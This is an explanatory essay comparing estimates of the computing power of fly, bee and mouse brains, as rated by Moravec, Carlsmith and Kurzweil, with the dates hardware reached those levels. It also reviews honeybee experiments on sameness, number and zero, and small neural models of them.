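# Did computers as powerful as animal brains ever match the animals?

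## How animal brains are rated in computer operations

A brain-compute estimate is a figure for how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a given brain does. Roboticists, computer scientists and forecasters have published such figures since at least the 1980s, nearly always for the human brain and often to predict when machines would match people. The same arithmetic works for any nervous system, and for a bee, a fly or a mouse it gives a far smaller requirement, which ordinary computers met years ago. If human-level machines should follow closely on human-level computing power, then by the same reasoning machines should already do what those animals do.

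A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to predict how much computing an AI system will need. Nobody can derive from first principles how many operations it takes to find food in a strange meadow or hold a conversation. But brains do these things, and anatomists can count their parts.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, summarizes the textbook picture of neurons and synapses. A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branches called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fiber. The fiber's ends meet other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike releases chemicals that push the receiving neuron toward or away from its own threshold. Neuroscientists often summarize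 the size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and these changes are a large part of how brains learn.

Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs done each second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The shorthand 1e9 means a 1 followed by nine zeros, so 3e9 is three billion. In 2020 a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, did up to 1e14 FLOP/s. Older writings use MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, since many instructions only move data around. Treating them as equal is imprecise, but the resulting error is much smaller than most disagreements between brain estimates.

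Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, loosely resemble biological ones. Their parameters are adjustable numbers, most of which scale a signal as it passes from one unit to another, so people often compare parameters with synapses. This comparison can mislead about speed. A simple network with a billion parameters that handles ten inputs per second performs about 1e10 multiplications per second, while a billion synapses that each receive one spike every ten seconds pass only 1e8 spikes per second.

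Running compute is the number of operations a finished system uses while doing a task, and training compute is the total number used to teach it beforehand. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. Brain-compute estimates are estimates of running compute, and they don't cover the compute needed to find or train a program that would run on that much.

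### Moravec's method: start from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already programmed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, settled on the retina, the thin sheet of tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through a million nerve fibers. Each fiber reports on one small patch of the image, indicating whether brightness differs across the patch (an edge) or over time (motion). One image therefore requires a million detections, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for a comparable detection, which gives:

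100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec then scales the retina's rating up by size. A human brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he rates it at 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions per second each, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons.

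Moravec supported his figure for the human brain by pointing to Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of the human figure, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one thirtieth efficiency. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, an efficiency of one third would also have sounded plausible.

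Moravec's figure for the retina may be much too low. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, argues that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, for instance, and signal that a predicted stimulus is absent. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith is very uncertain about these estimates, which depend heavily on the size of the image and on how the networks would scale up to a million output cells.

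Moravec's estimate also depends heavily on his choice to scale by volume. The brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, 100 billion against 100 million, so scaling the same 1,000 MIPS by neuron count gives 1e12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his answer. Carlsmith finds defensible scaling factors from 1e3 to 1e6, depending on whether one uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called this scaling step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

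### Carlsmith's method: count spikes through synapses

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), where it fed into a forecasting model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. He calls Moravec's approach the functional method and gives more weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which asks how much computing it would take to model the brain's signaling closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The unit of account is the spike through synapse, meaning the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The estimate is a sum of two terms:

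FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through synapse) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

Carlsmith assumes an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which is lower than many earlier estimators assumed, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse. One FLOP is enough for a simple model in which the spike adds the synaptic weight to a running total, and the higher figure leaves room for complications. Carlsmith also allows each neuron 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute whether it fires. The top of that range covers a simple form of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that level of detail unnecessary.

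For a human brain, with roughly 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each of the two terms ranges from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and the total has the same range to the nearest power of ten. Learning is a significant source of uncertainty, though various models of it plausibly fit within that range. Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain's slower and more diffuse chemical signals would not add much to the total, however much they affect behavior.

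One of the two terms has better support than the other. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, notes from one of the interviews behind the report, Pearlmutter says 1 to 100 low-precision FLOP per spike through a synapse is about right. But he expects the cost of firing decisions to be "in the noise", because a brain has so many fewer neurons than synapses. That opinion matters much more for insects than for people.

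### The honeybee, the fruit fly and the mouse

A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons in a brain of about 1 cubic millimeter, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*; a million is close enough here. For synapses, *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) assumes 1,000 per neuron, which makes a billion. Carlsmith's ranges stretch over several powers of ten, so a sensible middle value is one that lies as many times above the bottom as below the top: about 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike through synapse, and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Then:

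- synapses: 1e9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3e9 FLOP/s
- neurons: 1e6 × 10,000 = 1e10 FLOP/s

The total for the bee is about 1.3e10 FLOP/s. It ranges from 2e8 with every input at its lowest value to 1.1e12 with every input at its highest.

The count is better for the fruit fly because researchers have mapped its connectome, the full set of neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) puts it at 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. But *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports a direct count of 199,380 neurons. Using that figure would raise the fly's central estimate by about two fifths, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

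The mouse's neuron and synapse counts are both extrapolations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts a million neurons at about 1 percent of the mouse brain, which implies about 100 million in all. It also reports that the largest densely reconstructed volume of mouse brain, a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, makes up 0.2 percent of the brain and contains 523 million detected synapses. At that density, the whole brain would have about 260 billion synapses. That is probably too high, because *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) found synapses densest in regions such as the cortex and hippocampus and sparse in the brainstem and cerebellum. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* estimates 88.7 billion in the neocortex alone, by multiplying a measured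 density of 0.72 per cubic micrometer by a volume of 123.2 cubic millimeters. A round 200 billion for the whole brain falls between these two estimates.

The table uses Carlsmith's ranges for all three animals. For comparison, the last column uses Moravec's scaling by volume, which works out to about 67 MIPS per cubic millimeter of brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Low (FLOP/s) | Central (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) | Scaled from the retina by volume (instructions/s) |
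|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 2e7 | 1.6e9 | 1.5e11 | 3e6 |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 1 billion | 2e8 | 1.3e10 | 1.1e12 | 7e7 |
| Mouse | 100 million | 200 billion | 3e10 | 1.6e12 | 1.2e14 | 3e10 |

Each row's high estimate is several thousand times its low one, mostly because the number of operations needed to compute whether a neuron fires is uncertain. Those operations make up nine tenths of the fly's central estimate and about three quarters of the bee's. If Pearlmutter is right that they are negligible, the fly's estimate falls to 1.5e8 FLOP/s and the bee's to 3e9. Higher firing rates would raise the estimates. Carlsmith chose his rates with the human brain in mind, and insect neurons may fire faster. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the oxygen a fly's brain consumes by the energy used per spike and get an upper limit of about 4 spikes per second for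 the average neuron. At that rate, the fly's central estimate would roughly double and the bee's would rise about fourfold.

Estimates from brain simulation tend to lie near the top of these ranges. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for each mouse neuron and about 1e14 for the whole brain, close to the high value in the table. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* gives much higher figures, 1.2e15 FLOP/s for the fly and 1.2e16 for the bee, but the calculation appears to double-count. Its starting figure for the fly, 1e9 FLOP/s, already multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and by a firing rate of 10 per second. It then multiplies this by the 1.2e6 FLOP/s that a detailed model of one neuron requires. Multiplying 1.2e6 by the fly's 100,000 neurons alone gives 1.2e11, which is close to the fly's high value.

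### How far the methods disagree

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put "insect brainpower" at 1 MIPS, a million operations per second. The central bee estimate above is about thirteen thousand times that. If computer power doubles every year, as Moravec saw it doing in the late 1990s, the higher estimate delays the date at which a computer of a given price matches a bee's computing power by more than thirteen years.

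Moravec's ratings of insect and rodent brains are inconsistent. His 1998 journal article rates a housefly at 100 MIPS, assuming 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100,000 neurons, but his 2000 article describes robots with 10 MIPS as "barely insectlike". The 2000 article also rates a rat's one-gram brain at about 50,000 MIPS but calls a robot with 100,000 MIPS mouselike, although a mouse has a smaller brain than a rat. These were rough labels for a general audience, so anyone testing his forecasts has to specify which one they use.

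Even with the volume rule applied consistently, Moravec's ratings fall further below Carlsmith's as brains get smaller. Carlsmith's central human value of about 1e15 FLOP/s is ten times Moravec's, and the ratio is about fifty for the mouse, about two hundred for the bee and nearly six hundred for the fly. The gap widens because the smaller brains have more densely packed neurons. By the counts given above, a cubic millimeter of brain contains about 67,000 neurons in the human, 200,000 in the mouse, 810,000 in the bee and 3.5 million in the fly. The volume rule assigns the same 67 MIPS to every cubic millimeter, so it gives smaller brains less computing power per neuron. Moravec's per-neuron rule narrows the gap for the bee to about thirteenfold. The headline disagreement of a factor of ten thousand is therefore mostly about how to scale, and much less about what a neuron does.

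### What a rating can mean

Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so an estimate such as 1e10 FLOP/s for a bee can be read as an amount of computation that should be enough to do what the brain does. It need not be the smallest such amount, or a measurement of something inside the animal. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals", but you can work out a number that would do the same job. A cleverer design might need far fewer.

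Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed below 10 percent. The 1e13 to 1e17 range is wide because neuroscientists know little about which details matter. Estimates that include more detail are much larger. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, put the three levels of detail that their workshop participants found most plausible at 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the brain on narrow tasks and concluded that less than 1e15 would be enough. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 1e16 as a conventional reference unit, accurate to within a factor of ten, and explicitly does not claim that this much computing would literally reproduce a human mind.

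None of these figures include memory or the speed at which data moves, which often limit brain simulation more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of working memory, several times what the largest single processor offered in 2025, although that processor could do the arithmetic fast enough.

### Two claims that rest on the same number

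People use brain-compute estimates to make two claims that are easy to confuse. The sufficiency claim is that a computer with the rated FLOP/s could do what the brain does, given the right program. The pacing claim is that computers will gain the ability at about the time that hardware becomes available.

Carlsmith defends only the sufficiency claim. He warns that the right software "may be very hard to create", and that his best guesses, even if correct, do not imply that systems as capable as the human brain are coming soon. A machine that does an animal's job with no more than the rated computing power can support a claim of this kind, but a robot that performs badly on ample hardware can hardly refute it, because the robot may just have a bad program.

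Moravec opens his article by saying that the performance of AI machines "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers' access to faster hardware, and in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". As evidence, he noted that vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow complex gray patches at 10 MIPS, and follow roads at 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text improved along a similar path. He attributed the field's slow decades to hardware as well, arguing that the machines available to AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. But Moravec worked in the field and picked these few tasks in hindsight. They show programs for narrow jobs appearing once the hardware allowed, which doesn't establish that an animal's whole repertoire would appear on the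 same schedule.

If training a system takes a billion times more computation than using it once, as with ResNet-152, then a computer that can run a bee-level program may be far too weak to produce one. Moravec saw part of this problem, and imagined factory supercomputers that would do the learning and copy the results into cheap robots. But he still based his date for the arrival of humanlike robots on when computers that could run them would become affordable.

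For a long time, the pacing claim could not be tested on the human brain because no affordable machine came near the brain's rating. It can be tested on small animals. The table's highest estimate for a fly or a bee is a small fraction of what a single $10,000 processor could do in 2020, and its highest estimate for a mouse is about equal to what that processor could do.

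## Which animal was forecast for which year, and when the hardware arrived

Testing the pacing claim on an insect or a rodent requires the year a forecaster expected machines to match the animal and the year computers reached the computing power estimated for its brain. Hans Moravec made most of the dated forecasts, and he changed them several times.

### Moravec's reptiles, mice and monkeys

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, forecast a new generation of robots for each decade from 2000 to 2040 and compared the first three to animals. The best robots of 1991 had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. Between 2000 and 2010, computers a thousand times faster would give a general-purpose robot "the brain power of a reptile, and the personality of a washing machine", able to do chores but only by following its programs rigidly. Robots of 2010 to 2020 would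 learn like a small mammal. They would have several ways of doing each step of a task and favor those that had worked before, so an owner could slowly train them by saying "good" and "bad". Robots of 2020 to 2030 would rehearse tasks in a simulation of their surroundings and might be as smart as monkeys. Between 2030 and 2040, reasoning programs would give robots most human abilities.

Moravec's 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* keeps these generations and rates each in MIPS, but gives years only for the lizard (2010) and the human (2040). His essay of December 2000 also rates the mouse and the monkey without dating them. He did date them in 1991 and in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), where he expected the mouselike robot in about 30 years, the monkeylike one in about 40, and the humanlike one possibly within 50. His October 2000 slides, *Robots* (Moravec, 2000), give a different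 schedule.

| Written in | Reptile | Mouse or similar | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2000–2010 (1,000 MIPS) | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| 1999 | 2010 (5,000 MIPS) | no year (100,000 MIPS) | no year (5 million MIPS) | 2040 (100 million MIPS) |
| October 2000 | 2020 | 2030 ("larger mammals") | no year | mid-century |
| 2003 | 2020 (10,000 MIPS) | about 2033 (300,000 MIPS) | about 2043 (10 million MIPS) | by about 2053 (300 million MIPS) |

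Between 1991 and 2003, the forecast date for the mouse slipped by at least 13 years. The MIPS ratings also changed. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an updated reprint of the 1999 article, raises the lizard's rating to 20,000 MIPS but leaves its date at 2010, two years away, probably because nobody revised the sentence.

The computing power described as insect-level rose more than that for any other animal. In 1991 Moravec thought about 1 MIPS was enough for an insect. His December 2000 essay said that the personal computers of 1999, the fastest of which ran at about 1,000 MIPS, matched insect nervous systems. The 2008 reprint still describes computers as only powerful enough to function like insect nervous systems, although an ordinary desktop then did more than 10,000 MIPS. If the insect level rises whenever computers get faster, nobody can say when machines passed it,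 so the crossing dates below use the fixed ratings of the fly, the bee and the mouse.

Moravec's dates also include a long wait after the hardware arrives. In 2003, he put personal computers at 1,000 MIPS and thought that computing power at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. At that pace, they would have reached 300,000 MIPS by about 2011, yet he dated the mouselike robot to about 2033. He expected sales of simpler robots to pay for the development of cleverer ones, which takes time. He also reasoned that about 20 years of robot development had covered what took animals 200 million years to evolve, so the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry might take 35. A lack of mouselike robots in 2020 would therefore be evidence against the strict pacing claim but not against Moravec's 2003 forecast.

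Moravec described a result that would prove him wrong. If computing power is not what holds robots back, he wrote in 1999, researchers will eventually find a skill that they cannot give to a robot, even one whose computer is as powerful as the whole brain of an animal or person with that skill. He saw no evidence of such a skill, but he also thought that computers had only just matched the power of insect brains.

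### How his human estimate moved

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short memoir of Moravec's own forecasts, gives three successive estimates of the human brain's computing power. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 1e12 operations per second. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, and in 1974 he proposed wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could do this in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

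The money never came. In the mid-1980s Hans Moravec re-estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by neuron count. He got 1e13 calculations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons are usually much larger than retinal ones, and got 1e14, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

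Over roughly a decade, he made the target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the speed at a tenth of the price. His forecast date of about 2030 barely moved, because he had new data showing that computing costs had begun to fall faster in the 1990s.

### Kurzweil's formula

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil published a forecast of computing power that anyone can apply to a brain of any size. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2e16 for the human brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. The date comes from a curve that he fitted to twentieth-century machines:

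log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In the formula, the year is in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil's list of landmark dates starts with the human brain, but his rule of 200 calculations per second per connection can also be applied to smaller brains. With the synapse counts given earlier, the fly needs 1e10 calculations per second, the bee 2e11 and the mouse 4e13. By the formula, a $1,000 computer would reach these speeds in 2002, 2007 and 2015.

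For 2020 the formula gives about 1e15 per $1,000. The V100 graphics processor delivered about 1e13 per $1,000 that year, a hundredth as much. Kurzweil had assumed that from 2000 onward people would run neural networks on hardware at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary processors. That assumption does not close the gap, because people already run neural networks on graphics processors.

Kurzweil separated the sufficiency claim from the pacing claim more carefully than Moravec did. He called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come largely from copying the brain's design, which he thought scanners would make possible. His dates for insects and mice therefore apply only to hardware.

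### GPT-3 and the mouse

Twenty years later, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a different version of the comparison in a report that her colleague Karnofsky summarized in *Forecasting transformative AI*. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2055. Her method compares the sizes of AI models and brains, essentially treating one parameter as one synapse.

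On that scale, Karnofsky wrote in 2021, a large model from before 2020 was in the range of a honeybee brain, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-writing model, was a bit smaller than a mouse brain. He concluded that people should ask whether models of the very recent past seem "as smart as insects". If models prove more capable than animals with brains of similar size, he said, forecasters may be overestimating how large a model has to be to automate science, and if models prove less capable, forecasters may be underestimating it. This test is more useful than Moravec's search for a skill that no computer can have, because a result in either direction changes the forecast.

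The claim about GPT-3 can be checked by size and by speed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Karnofsky compared this with about 1 trillion synapses for a mouse, a figure he took from Wikipedia. By that figure, GPT-3 has about a sixth as many parameters as a mouse has synapses. By the earlier estimate of 200 billion synapses, it has nearly nine tenths as many.

For speed, each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every word the model produces. GPT-3 really works in word fragments, so this slightly undercounts. At three to four words a second, a quick speaking pace:

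175 billion × 2 × 3 to 4 = 1.05e12 to 1.4e12 FLOP/s

The central estimate for the mouse is 1.6e12 FLOP/s, so "a bit smaller" is right on both counts. But the close match in speed depends on assuming that GPT-3 writes at the pace of human speech. GPT-3 has no natural speed, and a server running it at 100 words a second would use 3.5e13 FLOP/s, more than twenty times the mouse's central estimate, without making the model more capable.

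The bee comparison also depends on how fast the model runs. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs close to the bee's central estimate of 1.3e10 FLOP/s to process one image a second, and more than twenty times that to process video at 30 frames a second. Comparing parameters with synapses avoids this problem, but requires assuming that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

Models also passed through the insect range quickly, so researchers had little time to study models of that size before much larger ones replaced them. The largest language model before GPT-3 was Microsoft's Turing NLG, introduced in February 2020 with 17 billion parameters. That is 17 times the bee's billion synapses and about a twelfth of the mouse's 200 billion. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Turing NLG.

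### The long stall

A test of these forecasts has to start from the computers that AI researchers actually had. Moravec wrote in 1998 that general computer power grew about a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. He called this period "the long stall".

Until about 1990, AI researchers used improvements in hardware to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the mid-1960s, by Moravec's account, military funding let AI laboratories use $10 million supercomputers. In the 1970s they made do with million-dollar machines, typically a PDP-10 that ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many bought a $100,000 VAX, and later in the decade a $10,000 Sun workstation, each running at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer ran at the same speed. After that prices had little further to fall, and speed rose quickly, reaching 30 MIPS for a typical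 AI program by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

Because of the stall, most of the early failures aren't evidence that computers as powerful as animal brains fall short of the animals. In about 1980 the Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying robot with a 1 MIPS computer, took five hours to cross 30 meters of obstacles. But a fruit fly's brain is equivalent to about 3 MIPS by the volume rule and 1,600 MIPS by Carlsmith's central estimate, so the Cart's performance can't show that fly-level computing is too little for fly-level behavior. For each animal, the relevant evidence comes only from the years after computers reached its estimated computing power.

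This argument is convenient for Moravec, since it excuses thirty years of slow progress in his own field. His best evidence is chess. Manufacturers lent chess programmers their fastest machines, and in forty years the programs rose from beginner to world champion while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. But chess suits fast search unusually well, so it is weak evidence about walking or seeing. The shortage of computers that held programs back was also partly a result of weak programs. By Moravec's own history, support for the field weakened partly because the first reasoning and translation programs had been unimpressive, which made it harder to pay for better computers.

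The date the hardware arrived also depends on whose computer counts. In an exchange with Moravec published with Moravec's article (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998), Robin Hanson asked whether progress follows the typical researcher's machine or the fastest one in the field. If it follows the typical machine, Hanson pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Five years later Moravec gave a reason why nobody had done this for mobile robots. A robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. He thought robotics might have blossomed sooner on supercomputers, but "pointlessly".

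### When computers passed the fly, the bee and the mouse

Four dated prices are enough for a rough calendar of the $1,000 computer:

- 1990: 1 MIPS.
- 1999: about 300 MIPS, since Apple's iBook laptop did just over 500 for $1,600.
- 2008: about 9,000 MIPS, since a $1,099 MacBook did about 10,000.
- 2020: about 1e13 FLOP/s, a tenth of a V100.

The dates below are based on steady exponential growth between these points and on counting one instruction as one FLOP. A tenfold difference between estimates of a brain's computing power then moves the date when computers match it by three and a half to six years, depending on the period.

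By the volume rule, a $1,000 computer passed the fly in 1992, the bee in 1997 and the mouse in 2010. Carlsmith's central estimates put those dates at 2003, 2009 and 2017, about 12 years later for the fly and the bee and about 7 for the mouse. If neurons' firing decisions take almost no computation, as Barak Pearlmutter thinks, the central dates move back to 1998 for the fly and 2005 for the bee. Carlsmith's high estimates give 2013 for the fly, 2016 for the bee and, if prices kept falling at the same pace after 2020, about 2024 for the mouse.

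Kurzweil wrote that errors of several powers of ten in a brain estimate shift the date by "a relatively small number of years". That was reasonable for a human brain decades away, but for a fly, a 12-year shift spans the time from the start of the personal-computer boom to when robot vacuum cleaners were already on sale. His formula also gave dates roughly six years too early for both the fly and the bee. At actual prices, a $1,000 computer reached his rating of the fly in about 2008 and of the bee in about 2013.

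Moravec's hardware forecast was more accurate than his robot forecast. By the ratings he used in 1999, a $1,000 computer matched the computing power of a lizard's brain in about 2006, a mouse's in about 2012 and a monkey's in about 2019. The lizard and mouse dates fall within the decades he had named in 1991, and the monkey date is a year early.

AI researchers could usually afford more than $1,000, and their machines were one to four years ahead of the dates for $1,000 computers. The dates for researchers' machines use Moravec's figures for AI programs in the 1990s, 1,000 MIPS for a fast desktop in 2000, 50,000 MIPS for the fastest desktops of 2008, and a whole V100 in 2020. Supercomputers were much further ahead. In 1998 the largest did a few million MIPS, more than the mouse's central estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and their owners wanted them for physics. Working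 robots lagged. According to Scientific American, most industrial robots in 2008 still had processors below 1,000 MIPS, less than the fly's central estimate, while a laptop had 10,000 MIPS.

All these dates are approximate. The 2020 figure is for a tenth of a processor, which can't be bought separately, and it leaves out the rest of the computer. Graphics processors in 2008 did arithmetic much faster than a laptop's main processor, so for programs that suited them, the crossings after about 2005 probably came some years earlier than the table shows.

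Training, by contrast, moves the dates later. The 1999 iBook, which was fast enough for a fly by the volume rule, would have needed more than 600 years to train ResNet-152, while a V100 could do it in little more than a day. The crossing date in the table is the fair starting date for skills that engineers program by hand, but the date is later for skills that a network has to learn from examples. For insects, that later date may be closer to the 2010s than the 1990s.

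In the table, single years under Carlsmith's method are central estimates, and the ranges run from his low values to his high ones.

| Animal | Forecast year | $1,000 computer, by volume | $1,000 computer, Carlsmith | AI research machine, by volume | AI research machine, Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 1999 for insects in general (Moravec); 2002 (Kurzweil's formula) | 1992 | 2003 (1995–2013) | 1991 | 2001 (1994–2010) |
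| Honeybee | 1999 for insects in general (Moravec); 2007 (Kurzweil's formula); large models before 2020 (Karnofsky) | 1997 | 2009 (1998–2016) | 1995 | 2005 (1997–2013) |
| Mouse | 2010–2020, later about 2033 (Moravec); 2015 (Kurzweil's formula); just short of it in 2020 (Karnofsky) | 2010 | 2017 (2010–2024) | 2007 | 2013 (2007–2020) |

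## What bees, flies and rodents can do

Honeybees are unusually easy to test because a forager that finds sugar water keeps flying back for more. An experimenter can mark one bee with a dot of paint and train her over dozens of visits.

### Same, different, number and zero

Honeybees can learn to pick whichever pattern matches one they have just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews the experiments, beginning with one that Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001. Each bee passed a sample, such as a blue disk, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between an arm marked blue and one marked yellow. The arm that matched the sample held sugar water. The sample and the rewarded side kept changing, so bees could not succeed by always choosing the same color or side. After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colors with vertical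 and horizontal gratings that the bees had never seen in the maze, and the bees still tended to choose the match. Bees trained on gratings did the same with colors, and the rule also carried over from odors to colors. Other bees learned the opposite rule and chose the arm that differed from the sample.

The bees chose correctly around 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, according to *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018). They were trained for sixty trials, whereas a bee can learn a simple link between an odor or a color and food in three. Later experimenters lengthened the path from the sample to the choice and found that the memory of the sample lasts about five seconds.

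The same method works with numbers. Bees saw two or three items at the entrance to a tunnel and learned to choose the display with the same number, even when the colors, shapes and layout were new. They sometimes failed with four items and did worse with more. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (Pahl, Si and Zhang, 2013) reports that insects in studies across the field could not tell apart quantities greater than four.

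The claim about zero comes from an experiment by Scarlett Howard and colleagues. They trained some bees to choose the display with fewer shapes and others to choose the one with more. In tests that included a blank display, the bees trained to choose fewer tended to prefer it, as if zero were a quantity smaller than one. They also did better when the two numbers were further apart, as people do when estimating quantities at a glance.

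### Simple cues and very small models

Displays with more shapes also differ in other ways. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested whether bees were using those differences. They used the shapes from the zero experiment, which always covered the same total area in black. Even so, displays with more shapes have more edge, usually a larger outline around the group, and more alternation between dark and light (spatial frequency).

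Ten bees found sugar at the displays with more shapes and bitter quinine at those with fewer, and ten learned the reverse. They took 41 choices on average to get eight out of ten right. With a new shape, 71 percent of their choices followed the rule. The same bees then chose between two displays with two shapes each, but one display had more edge, a larger outline and a higher spatial frequency. A bee that went by number should have had no preference, but about two thirds of the choices followed these visual cues. In a last test, the cues and the number favored opposite displays, and 63 percent of the choices followed the cues.

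MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons. Seven respond to different spatial frequencies, one adds up their signals to produce the choice, and one signals reward or punishment. The model learned the rules "more" and "fewer" and applied them to new shapes, larger numbers and the blank display. A blank display has no edges or alternation between light and dark, so a network trained to choose displays with less of both will choose it without any concept of zero.

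*Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) describes a model that uses even fewer neurons by relying on how bees inspect a display. A bee flies over the items one by one from one or two centimeters away, so she sees the display as if a spotlight were moving across it. In the model, one neuron fires when the brightness changes. It strongly excites a second neuron, which registers only that a change happened recently, and weakly excites a third, which adds up the changes. The fourth subtracts the third's activity from the second's, so a high value at the end of a scan means few items. The model ranked the blank display as the smallest number and, like the bees, did better with larger differences. It also outperformed the bees, which had failed to choose zero over two.

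But much of the solution was built into the model. For the zero task, Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal flight path that crosses each item exactly once. The rest of the bee's brain would have to hold that path and remember which items she has already visited. The model does make testable predictions. Bees should underestimate a number if something delays them in the middle of a scan, and they should be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers.

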